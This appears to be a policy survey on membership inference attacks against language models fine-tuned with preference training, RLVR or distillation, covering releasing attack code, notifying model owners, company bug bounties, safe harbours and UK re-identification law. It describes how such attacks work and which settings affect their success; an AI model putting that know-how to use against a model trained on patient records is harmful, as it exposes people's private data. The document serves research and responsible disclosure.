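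Another recommendation is to think about harm when designing the experiment, instead of adding an ethics statement at the end. The survey praises a team led by Parikh that planted invented private details in its training data and then tried to recover them, so a successful attack exposed nobody. The same approach works for membership inference. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on invented patient notes can publish the scripts, the splits and the model, while one who uses real notes will probably have to withhold the splits and the model, even if the conference asks for them.

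Invented data may not leak the way real data does. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the notes their attack detected tended to contain many symbols other than letters and digits. Invented notes might be tidier than a doctor's real ones, which could make a model look safer than it is.

### What conferences ask

The AISTATS checklist covers both reproducibility and harm but doesn't connect them. Several of its 18 questions concern code and the details another team would need to repeat the work. A few concern whether the people who provided the data consented, whether the data contains personal information, and what risks human participants faced. None concerns how others could misuse the method after publication. Feng and colleagues could therefore complete the checklist for an attack on people's privacy without mentioning misuse.

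Other large conferences go further, at least in their 2025 rules. USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, expects authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they hold back. It also requires them to discuss ethics. Liu and colleagues' paper fits that pattern, with an ethics statement followed by an open science section. Separating the two may encourage contradictions like the one in that paper, since authors can write a cautious ethics statement and then a generous open science section.

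NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks for code too, but authors may answer "no" and give a reason. It also asks about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The examples in that question don't include attack scripts, so an author could easily decide that the question doesn't apply.

ACL's checklist includes a question that fits the clinical attack better. Authors who build on restricted data must say whether the intended use of what they made is compatible with the data's access conditions. The answer is fairly clear for a model trained on MIMIC-III or a list of the notes used to train it, but the question gives little guidance on a script that contains no patient data.

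General questions about harm also don't help conferences tell risky releases from harmless ones, because the answer is the same for nearly every attack paper. Lent and colleagues discuss a checklist that other researchers proposed for language technology, which asks, for example, whether anyone could use the work to harm or oppress people. They point out that in security research the answer will typically be "yes". Conferences would learn more by asking whose records the release could expose and what an attacker would still need after downloading it.

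In the clinical case, two people read the paper and objected. Their objections worked better than a form would have, but that kind of check depends on who reviews the paper. No ethics reviewer seems to have made a similar demand of PREMIA, although both papers describe attacks that use a reference model to find people's data. The data may explain some of the difference, since Stack Exchange answers are already public and hospital notes are not.

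### When a repeatable result needs the risky part

Small choices in an attack can greatly change its results, which is the best scientific reason to publish the code. Liu and colleagues found that temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are, had only a modest effect on DIBA's AUROC but changed the share of members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate by up to a factor of two.

The source of the answers can matter as much. For one model, DIBA caught 7.3% of members when it measured drift on answers from the released model, but 3.6% when it used answers from the earlier checkpoint. AUROC barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.704. The effect was much smaller for the larger models, and with about 500 test prompts, some of it may be due to chance. Still, someone who rebuilt the attack from a summary and chose the wrong source could conclude that a leaking model was safe.

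This is also a problem for researchers who compare attacks. Lu and colleagues tested Leaky against 12 older methods, each with settings they could have chosen well or badly. Authors have an incentive to tune their own attack more carefully than the attacks they compare it with. Public code makes it easier for others to check for this, and a reader who can't run the code has to trust the comparison.

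The same sensitivity is also a reason for caution, because if the details are hard to get right, working code gives an unskilled attacker more than the paper does. The extra help would be small for PREMIA, whose formula is nearly the whole attack, and larger for DIBA, which combines several measurements in a trained classifier. It would probably be largest for Leaky if the release included the reference models. The releases most useful to other researchers therefore tend to be the most useful to attackers too.

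The conflict is sharpest over the lists of members and non-members. To repeat the clinical experiment exactly, a team needs to know which notes were in the training set, the same information the attack tries to reveal. The restriction to people with access to the data solves this problem quite well, because anyone who qualifies may already read the notes.

Artifact evaluation can partly make up for withholding the scripts. Many computing conferences have a committee that runs authors' code and awards badges to papers that pass. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, has one badge for publicly available artifacts and others for artifacts that evaluators have tested. Authors can earn the second kind by giving their code only to the evaluators, so readers know that someone independent ran it.

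An evaluation of this kind checks the attack only as it stood at publication. It doesn't let another team try the code on a new training method, as Lu and colleagues did with DIBA when they found it performed close to guessing on most of their distilled models. It also doesn't let the hospital test its own model. Restricted code can meet a conference's demand for evidence and still be unavailable to the people who would use it for defence.

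## Should the model's owner be told before publication?

In computer security, researchers normally warn whoever can fix a flaw before they publish it. This makes sense for a leaking model that a company runs on its own servers. It is a poor fit for most attacks on alignment training, because they reveal a weakness in a training method that nobody owns. Also, nobody can repair the copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

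### Why security researchers give notice

USENIX expects researchers to tell the responsible party as soon as they discover a flaw, and to make a convincing case for any delay. It explained why in the 2025 ethics guidelines for its security conference. Publishing a flaw before the owner can fix it exposes people to attack, but so does keeping quiet, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently and fixes take time to develop.

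A publication deadline gives owners who would rather do nothing a reason to act. With three months' notice of a leak, a hospital can restrict access to its model or take it offline before anyone reads about the attack. If it knew that the researchers would never publish, it might decide that living with an undisclosed leak was cheaper than fixing it.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had made ChatGPT output passages of its training data, recovering over 10,000 examples for about $200 in queries. Although this was data extraction rather than membership inference, it is a useful example of notifying a model's only owner.

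Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited another 90 days before publishing. In early August, several other researchers independently found the same underlying exploit but didn't realise that the output was training data. Nasr and colleagues hadn't realised this at first either, which may explain some of the 50 days before they told OpenAI, but the episode still supports USENIX's argument for early notice.

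After the 90 days, the researchers wrote that they believed it was safe to publish. In their disclosure statement, they don't say what OpenAI had changed. They also shared their findings with the developers of the openly available models they had studied, such as LLaMA and Falcon, but mention a waiting period only for ChatGPT.

In a later case, the flaw was still there when the deadline arrived. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted long stretches of copyrighted books from models made by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. They told the companies on 9 September 2025, and all except xAI acknowledged the report. In late November they noticed that Anthropic no longer offered the affected model in its Claude app, though they don't say whether this was related to their report.

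The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on 9 December, and Ahmed and colleagues published the following month. They released full comparisons of the extracted text with the original only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are both out of copyright.

The 90-day wait was designed for situations like these two, where each affected product had a single owner, who could change it for every user at once.

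### What conferences require

Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten leading security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026, and any ethics pages they referred to. Most calls either didn't mention disclosure or didn't specify which discoveries authors had to disclose. Organisers who did specify asked about security vulnerabilities. NDSS, a security conference, has asked for disclosure plans only for vulnerabilities. PETS, the main conference devoted to privacy technology, has listed privacy attacks among its ethical concerns since 2020 but has not required authors to tell anyone about them.

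The closest thing to a privacy rule was an ambiguous sentence that three conferences used for several years. After asking authors how they would disclose vulnerabilities, the organisers added that "the same applies" to papers dealing with personal data. Authors could read this as a duty to report privacy problems or only as a duty to handle personal data carefully. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy dropped the implication in 2021, and USENIX Security dropped the reference to personal data in 2023.

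For its 2027 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has separate rules for three situations:

- Authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system must disclose it by the deadline for answering reviewers. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors don't, and the chairs will consider a longer wait only in exceptional cases.
- Authors who work with personal data must explain how they have reduced the harm to the people it identifies.
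- Authors who develop a new kind of attack should discuss whether and how people could use it for harm.

A team that attacked a hospital's live model with real patients' notes would probably fall under all three rules. Leaky, the attack on on-policy distillation, would fall only under the last, because Lu and colleagues tested it on models they had trained themselves, using public data. They would have to discuss misuse but wouldn't have to warn anybody.

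USENIX's 2025 call is general in tone, as Koch and colleagues say, but the accompanying guidelines are explicit about early disclosure. Authors don't have to follow those guidelines to the letter. For 2027, USENIX still strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It requires an appendix on code and data, where authors may cite "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold material from the public. USENIX still asks them to share that material with reviewers if they can.

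PETS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 has no disclosure rule of its own and refers authors to separate guidelines for ethical research. It asks anyone who tests only on synthetic data, or on data with no bearing on privacy, to explain why the results would apply to real uses. A team that has tested its attack only on maths problems therefore has a reason to try it on a real model, which would have an owner who could be warned before publication.

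### What researchers report doing

Koch and colleagues also checked what authors at these conferences said they had done. They looked only at papers that searched for actual flaws, excluding theoretical work and proposed defences.

| Papers | Told everyone responsible | Told some of them | Reported no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 on security | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| 19 on privacy | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Some of the security researchers who didn't tell everyone gave reasons. One team found that newer versions of the software had already fixed the bugs. Another couldn't contact the anonymous owners of flawed blockchain programs, and a third had found too many flaws to handle them all.

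The gap between 70% and 21% is too large to be due to chance, but it provides little direct evidence about membership inference. Koch and colleagues looked for privacy papers by searching titles and abstracts for the main European or Californian privacy law together with a word such as "violation". The search found studies of cookie banners, phone apps and marketing emails, and none of the 19 is about attacking a trained model. The researchers acknowledge that the search favoured work on legal compliance.

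Lent and colleagues surveyed language-technology papers, which are closer to the subject, and found no reports of coordinated disclosure. Their survey and Koch and colleagues' count both include only what authors wrote down.

Koch and colleagues argue that the security procedure may not suit privacy research, rather than concluding that privacy researchers are careless. They go through the procedure in four steps to show where it fails. Their argument is about privacy research in general, so each step needs checking against attacks on alignment training.

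### Does the security argument carry over?

The first step is to identify a harm. Security researchers assume that someone will eventually exploit any flaw left open. Koch and colleagues think this assumption fails for compliance research, because a company can break a privacy law without hurting anyone, and laws differ between countries. They think the assumption holds for attacks that use a security flaw to expose people, such as tracing supposedly anonymous payments in the cryptocurrency Monero.

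Membership inference looks more like the Monero case than like a faulty cookie banner. But the harm depends heavily on the data, and a blanket duty to warn would apply equally to a model trained on HIV patients' records and one trained on competition maths. Koch and colleagues suggest assessing research on the collection of personal data case by case, and that seems right here too.

The second step is to reproduce the problem, so that the owner gets evidence along with the warning. A security researcher can run the exploit again, but privacy researchers often have weaker evidence. For example, they may see an app send personal data to a server without knowing whether the server stores it.

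Someone who runs a membership test on another organisation's model can't tell which results are right without the list of training records. They could try the test on the records of people they know were patients, but that would invade the privacy they want to protect.

Results from the researchers' own models may not apply to the owner's model either. Liu and colleagues found that DIBA, their attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually detected more in models trained with the DAPO algorithm than in those trained with GRPO. The difference disappeared in models that read images, apparently because DAPO training had gone badly and the model had learned little. The share of members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate also fell roughly tenfold compared with the text models. A hospital told only that "RLVR leaks" would not know whether its own model does.

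But the hospital can find out, because it knows which records it used. A useful warning would therefore include working scripts, even if the researchers don't plan to publish them.

The third step is to find the responsible party. Koch and colleagues list four kinds: the supplier of a faulty component, the developer, the platform that distributes the product, and the authorities. For a medical model, these might be the company that made the base model, the hospital that fine-tuned it, Hugging Face, and the data protection regulator.

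Choosing whom to tell is partly a political decision. Telling only the developer may help it avoid a fine it deserves, while telling the regulator may lead to one. One team in the sample told app developers about violations and deliberately didn't tell the authorities, to spare the developers financial harm. Another based its messages to companies on earlier research that found website owners were more likely to fix a problem if the message mentioned fines. Researchers who find a leak in a hospital's model would face the same choice, since the leak could affect whether European privacy law applies to the model.

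The choice is harder still when the test is meant to catch a developer that trained on someone else's private problems. Warning that developer first would give it time to withdraw the model or start paraphrasing the model's output. A company that suspects its problems have been used would do better to download the weights and run the test before contacting the developer.

The last step, disclosure itself, can have bad effects. Koch and colleagues cite a study that found more attacks on software flaws with a patch than on flaws that were secret or had been published without one. They also worry that companies will put less effort into privacy if they can count on researchers to find their mistakes for free. This seems plausible for a large company with a security team, but much less so for a hospital that has never heard of membership inference.

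### A training method has no owner

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. Disclosure means telling whoever can fix the flaw in a product, and notification means telling the owners of the affected machines. For ordinary software, the maker writes one patch and the owners install it.

Neither task works well for a weakness in a training method. PREMIA, DIBA and Leaky exploit the changes that preference training, RLVR and OPD make to a model, and the inventors of those methods can't recall them. The closest thing to a manufacturer is a team that maintains training software, such as the VeRL framework that Liu and colleagues used. Such a team could add a warning or a differential privacy option.

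Researchers would need to notify everyone who has used the training method on sensitive data. They can't identify them all, because many developers don't say how they trained a model or on what data. USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA when a flaw is widespread. That could spread a warning further, although the coordinator wouldn't have a complete list of developers either.

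Liu and colleagues' promise of responsible disclosure is hard to interpret because they trained the attacked models themselves and had no outside owner to tell. In the main text of their paper, Lu and colleagues don't mention warning anyone, and it is hard to see whom they should have warned.

When an attack targets a method, publishing the paper is the practical way to notify the developers who use it. A delay protects few people if no one is working on a fix, and meanwhile more developers will train and publish models that leak. A short delay may still be justified if the maintainers of a popular training framework can add a defence quickly.

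If the researchers, or anyone who uses their code, try the attack on a particular organisation's model, there is then an owner to warn, even though the code is the same. The researchers could publish the method at once and withhold the model's name until its owner has had time to respond. This protects the owner only as long as nobody else thinks of attacking that model, so it works better for an obscure model than for a famous one. Nasr and colleagues didn't have to separate the method from the model's name when they attacked ChatGPT, because as far as they knew their new attack worked on no other company's product.

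### What could the owner fix?

An owner who gets a warning can retrain the model, limit what it outputs, withdraw it, or notify the people whose data it was trained on.

Retraining with differential privacy deals with the cause, but in Lu and colleagues' medical test it removed nearly all the benefit of training. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, kept about 60% of that benefit and cut the share of training-set members identified at a 1% false positive rate from 74% to 27%. A hospital might reasonably think 27% is still too many.

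Publishing a repaired model could also make the old one easier to attack. A version retrained without a given record, or with the record's influence limited by differential privacy, might be a very good reference model for testing whether the old one was trained on that record. Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment training, but it follows from how the attacks work. An owner whose old model is already in circulation should consider this risk before releasing the new one.

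Limiting outputs is faster and lets the owner keep the same model, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest it helps only partly. On the same medical model, trained without LoRA, the text-only version of Leaky still identified 39% of members.

An owner can also alter the text of a model's answers. Liu and colleagues garbled some of the characters, which cut the share of members that DIBA identified at a 0.1% false positive rate from 7.3% to 1.3% on one model. But the answers became much less fluent. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model is choosing among at each point, rose from 1.09 to 3.35.

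Paraphrasing cut the share to 0.3%, but in that test the paraphrase only had to preserve the final answer to a maths problem. A doctor's question may have no single answer, and a small change in wording could alter the advice, so a hospital would have to check the paraphrases for medical errors before relying on them.

Withdrawing a model from the owner's servers stops new queries immediately. It also takes the model away from everyone who uses it properly, which is a serious loss if doctors depend on it.

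The last option is to tell the people in the data, whom Koch and colleagues' list of responsible parties leaves out. Usually only the owner can do this, because the researchers don't know who those people are. A letter would let patients complain, or ask questions if an insurer raised their premiums. But they can't change the fact that they were patients, and a letter from an HIV clinic could reveal a diagnosis to someone else in the household. The owner would have to weigh that risk against the chance that anyone will run the attack.

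### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these measures fixes a copy of the weights that someone has already downloaded. Retraining produces a new file but leaves the old one unchanged. A filter on the hospital's server doesn't affect a model running on the attacker's computer. Withdrawing the model stops further downloads from one website, and a letter to patients doesn't change what an attacker can learn from the file.

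Software patches can reach copies already in use because the people who run the software want to be safe and install them. An attacker has no reason to replace a leaking model with a safer one, so giving the owner 90 days instead of a week doesn't help with copies already in circulation.

Even so, a warning is worth giving because it lets the owner take the file down before the paper draws attention to it, as the US National Institutes of Health did with its genetic averages in 2008. That could prevent most of the exposure for a model with only a dozen downloads, though it would prevent very little for a popular one. A warning also helps the owner avoid repeating the mistake in the next version.

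Most of this takes days or weeks, although a hospital may need longer to get legal advice and decide what to tell patients. The most urgent request is to stop the downloads while it decides, because a later fix won't change copies that people have already downloaded.

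## Where can such a flaw be reported, and what protects the person reporting it?

A researcher who finds membership leakage in a company's model can often report it, but seldom through a channel designed for such flaws. Among Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Microsoft has listed membership inference as a separate vulnerability, and it rates even the worst cases as moderate. Legal protection is also uneven, and much of it consists of voluntary promises by companies. The conditions on those promises suit someone probing a website better than someone testing hundreds of records against a model.

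### What companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of them (36%), not even an email address. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave only a contact address. Among companies that develop the underlying models, only 8% had no channel.

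Of the 264 companies, 48 mentioned AI flaws. Four accepted reports of inference attacks and one refused them, while four accepted reports of data leakage and two refused them. Piao and colleagues don't count membership inference separately, so even fewer companies may have considered it. But a company that doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed one that its policy didn't cover.

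Some companies explained why they turn down certain AI reports. Eight wanted a demonstrable effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five objected to results that nobody could reliably reproduce, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

A company could object to a membership report on the grounds that every trained model treats its training data a little differently from other data, or that the harm depends on whose data it is. It could also object that the result for a single record can change when the developer retrains the model, as Hayes and colleagues found. A researcher therefore needs to send error rates measured on many records rather than one striking match.

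The survey doesn't cover hospitals that fine-tune a model for their own use, and such a hospital may never have thought about bug reports. In the EU, privacy law normally requires a hospital to have a data protection officer and publish that person's contact details. The officer is probably a better contact for reporting a membership inference flaw than the IT help desk.

### Microsoft

Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings for software flaws to AI systems in August 2023. The new categories included "inferential information disclosure", which means working out confidential information from a model's responses. These are the ratings Microsoft gave for attacks on training data in the November 2024 version, on a scale that runs from low through moderate and important to critical:

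| What the attacker learns | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole dataset | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown detail of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A copy of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |

It is reasonable to rate copying a record as more severe than testing whether it was in the training data, since someone running a membership test already has the record. But the ratings depend on how confidential the data is, not on what membership reveals. If an HIV clinic trained the model on its patients' records, membership reveals the diagnosis, and the attack does as much damage as one that infers an unknown detail.

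Microsoft counts an attack only if it gives the attacker a "sufficient" level of confidence, but it doesn't put a number on that. How often a match is right depends on the share of members among the candidates as well as on the attack's error rates, so a useful report would state both.

Rewards depend on the flaw's rating. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer AI assistant and was last revised in October 2026, pays $1,000 for a complete report of a moderate flaw of this kind and $100 for an incomplete one. It pays nothing for a low-rated flaw, so someone who proved that a model had trained on a particular public web page could expect no money. Even $1,000 may not cover the computing costs of an attack that needs its own reference models.

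Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A membership leak comes from a model's training, so a researcher who finds one through Copilot would first have to work out whose model produced the answer. Flaws already known to security researchers typically earn no reward, so a report made by running someone else's published attack script might not qualify.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

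Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, researchers could report attacks that reconstructed sensitive, non-public training examples word for word. Google wrote that this was "also called membership inference", but it is data extraction. On a literal reading, someone who only confirmed that a patient's record was in the training data would not have qualified.

Google moved reports of AI flaws into a separate programme later that year, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek reported that the new programme pays up to $15,000 for getting sensitive data out of a product. Membership inference gives only a yes-or-no answer about a record the attacker already has, so it is doubtful whether it would count.

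In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its main categories are harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. Leaks of training data are not on the list, although a researcher might argue that the contents of a licensed dataset are proprietary.

OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A leak through the probabilities a hosted model returns might qualify, because OpenAI could stop returning them. A leak that OpenAI could fix only by retraining the model probably wouldn't.

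OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software flaws, covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of OpenAI's data but excludes safety problems in a model's behaviour or content. A membership inference attack exposes confidential data by measuring the model's behaviour, so the policy could either cover or exclude it.

In the July 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI offered academics a more promising route. It invited them to email papers on subjects including the disclosure of training data, and said it might pay for them in very limited cases.

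Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, covers technical flaws in the company's websites and systems but excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules also cover only infrastructure and code, but they list an email address for reporting safety problems in models. Researchers can also apply to join Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so anyone planning to publish attack code should read the agreement's terms first.

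### A security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw?

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has written down a distinction that many companies apply without explaining it. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, a problem is a security vulnerability if people can reproduce it and it meets three conditions:

- The problem is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
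- Malicious people could use it to do concrete harm in the near future.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly apply it.

Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, it will usually wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to a longer wait. It classes most other problems, such as deception or flattering users, as behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice.

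A leak of patient records from a hospital's model would meet the undesirability condition, and it would also meet the harm condition if membership revealed a diagnosis. The last condition would depend on where the model was running. On its own server, the hospital can withhold probabilities or paraphrase the answers, though neither is a complete fix. It can do nothing about copies that have already been downloaded. The same leak could therefore be a security vulnerability on the hospital's server but not on Hugging Face.

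A leak doesn't look much like a behavioural flaw either, because a leaking model may answer every question correctly and politely. The evidence is small differences between probabilities, which an ordinary user would never notice because they appear only when someone compares many records.

For behavioural flaws, Transluce asks whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy or publicity would protect people better in the meantime. These questions work quite well here too. If the weights are already public, there is little point in waiting for a fix. Publicity could warn other hospitals not to train models the same way, but it could also lead an attacker to the old weights.

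Transluce can deal with that conflict by publishing less. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially about open models that nobody can patch, and may tell the developer more than the public. A team following this policy could give the hospital its scripts and results and publish only the fact that this kind of training leaks.

The policy also serves to meet AEF-1, an industry standard in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets out minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

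### Proposals for a shared system

Some researchers have proposed a separate reporting system for AI problems because they are hard to classify. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a machine-learning model has no clear line between working and broken. People expect it to make some mistakes, so a report needs statistics, and fixing a problem may mean retraining the model or changing its purpose.

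Under one proposal, the broader term "flaw" would replace "vulnerability" and cover any unexpected behaviour outside what the developer intended the model to do. Developers would state a model's purpose and limits in its model card, the document that describes it. An automated process would help check reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

Much would then depend on the wording of the model card. If the hospital wrote that its model must not reveal who its patients were, a successful membership attack would clearly be a flaw. If the card didn't mention privacy, the hospital could reply that all trained models leak a little information about their training data, and the panel would have to decide whether the attack showed a flaw. This would give developers some incentive to promise as little as possible.

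A leak through a model's outputs has been treated as an ordinary vulnerability before. According to Cattell and colleagues, the first CVE number for a problem caused by a machine-learning model went to an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. An outsider with enough example emails and their scores from the filter could build a copy and use it to look for ways past the original. The remedy involved limiting the information the system returned. Doing the same for a hosted model would reduce membership leakage but not stop it, as the text-only version of Leaky shows.

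In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a plan they published with 32 co-authors in 2025. Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names any policy it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, they would also report how often the flaw occurs. For membership inference, the obvious measure would be the share of training records the attack correctly identifies at a low false positive rate, with a description of the records tested.

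A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including data providers, developers and the sites that host models. This would help when a training method causes a leak, although it could notify only the developers it knew had used the method.

Companies have adopted parts of this programme, or arrived at them independently. OpenAI's 2026 bounty covers more than security flaws, as Longpre and Appel had urged, and the bug bounty company HackerOne now offers a standard legal promise for AI research. Central coordination seems further off. Anthropic, for example, asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI companies to report it to each one separately.

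### New deadlines for software flaws

The disclosure plans that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 cover flaws that AI helps to find in other people's software. They set no deadline for either company to deal with a flaw reported in its own models.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortens the time the company gives software makers before it discloses a flaw. From 1 January 2027, makers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for all others, instead of 90. If a maker doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details.

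Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. AI models can now help write fixes, so makers need less time, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

Only the second reason applies well to membership inference. If AI makes it easier to rediscover an attack, a long silence protects fewer people. But faster coding would not help much with fixing a leaking model. Differential privacy would still make a medical model lose much of what it had learned, however quickly an AI system could set up the training run. Anthropic itself allows more time for flaws that makers can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

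OpenAI's plan, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, described on 22 October, is for critical flaws in software that many products share. It grew out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. It has five stages:

1. The software's maintainers and their partners confirm the flaw and test a fix.
2. Some affected organisations get an early warning so that they can prepare.
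3. The responders bring in governments.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, based on how well each can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the information its job requires, which can range from signs of an attack to working attack code.

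Staged warnings might suit a leak that a change to a widely used training framework could reduce. The framework's maintainers could get the full scripts, and hospitals could get a warning to postpone publishing new models. But the last stage would not reduce the leak in old copies of a model.

### Promises not to sue

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. A safe harbour usually protects only research that the policy allows, so a researcher whose subject is out of scope may have no protection, even if the company is interested in the report.

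Anthropic promises not to pursue people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it reserves the right to judge whether they did. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so the promise may not cover a membership attack at all.

The conditions are also poorly suited to membership leaks. Researchers must do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw, avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic, and keep none of the data they collect. One match could be luck, so proving a membership leak takes hundreds of tests. Estimating the false positive rate from 500 non-members with the text-only version of Leaky would take about two to four million queries, and the researchers would need to keep the results to calculate the rate.

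Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it gives written notice, although it says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. It invites people who are unsure whether their research fits the policy to ask before they start, which would be wise in this case. OpenAI's rules were clearer, at least in July 2024, when it explicitly extended its safe harbour to research on problems in its models.

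HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has tried to make such promises standard. In January 2026 it introduced a voluntary Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over work the company authorised.

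The framework is partly a response to a gap in US policy. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone studying privacy leaks can't be sure that their work counts as security research.

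HackerOne's safe harbour protects researchers only from legal claims by companies that adopt it. If a patient sues a researcher for testing whether their medical record was in the training data, a company that has adopted the safe harbour can support the researcher but can't waive the patient's rights. The safe harbour field in Anthropic's May 2026 HackerOne policy record is empty, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic has refused to adopt it.

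Someone who downloads a model and attacks it on their own computer isn't entering anyone else's system, so laws against unauthorised access seem less of a threat. Privacy law still applies to the records they test, and the model's licence may restrict how they use it.

Disclose.io, a project on the legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten AI bills from seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of them gives researchers a safe harbour, though they don't create offences or liability for researchers either. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

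The review is about researchers who use AI models to test other systems, so it applies only indirectly to people who attack the models themselves. The bills target large developers and catastrophic harm, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which a leak of hospital records would not normally reach. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. A membership attack only reveals information, so it impairs neither.

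### The British offence of re-identifying people

Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 is more directly relevant. It makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Data counts as de-identified if nobody can link it to a particular person without further information.

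It is uncertain whether a membership test could break this law. The tester usually starts with a named record, so in one sense there is nobody left to identify. But suppose a hospital removes the names from its notes before training a model on them, and a researcher tests whether a named patient's notes were in the training data. A reliable match would link one of the hospital's nameless records to that patient. A prosecutor could call that re-identification, while the defence could reply that the model contains no record to re-identify and that the result is only a probability.

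Section 172 gives a defence to people who test how well de-identification works. They must not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress, and must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest. They must also notify the data protection regulator or the responsible organisation without undue delay and, if feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification.

The British defence allows far less time for notification than security researchers are used to. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the ChatGPT leak 50 days after they discovered it. A team that wants to rely on the defence should work out whom to notify before it runs the test. It could instead get the hospital's consent or test a model trained on invented notes, neither of which should involve the offence.

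### Employees

A company's own staff are best placed to detect a membership leak because they can see the training records. But telling outsiders is harder for them, because they are bound by contracts and confidentiality rules, and bug bounties and safe harbours are mainly for independent researchers.

The most convincing evidence of a membership leak that an employee could give an outside evaluator would be the attack's results together with the list of records used in training. A company would almost certainly treat that list as sensitive information.

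## Do academic-use restrictions work?

Academic-use restrictions stop people who follow rules and people who would try an attack only if it took no effort. They do much less to stop someone who can rebuild the attack from the paper, and AI agents are making such rebuilding easier. They also shut out many of the people who would use the code to protect patients.

### What each kind of restriction can enforce

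A statement in a paper, such as the promise by DIBA's developers to limit it to academic use, doesn't enforce that limit. People can download the code without reading the paper, and they don't agree to any terms by downloading it. If the repository has no licence, copyright law gives outsiders no general permission to reuse the code. A hospital's lawyers might therefore forbid its use, but this wouldn't deter an attacker.

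A research-only licence turns a request to limit use to research into a legal condition. The copyright holder can sue someone who breaks it, but only after finding out, and an attacker who runs the code on a private computer leaves no public trace. Copyright protects the code but not the idea, so anyone who writes their own version from the paper doesn't need the licence. The threat of a copyright claim is also unlikely to deter an insurer that is willing to misuse stolen medical records.

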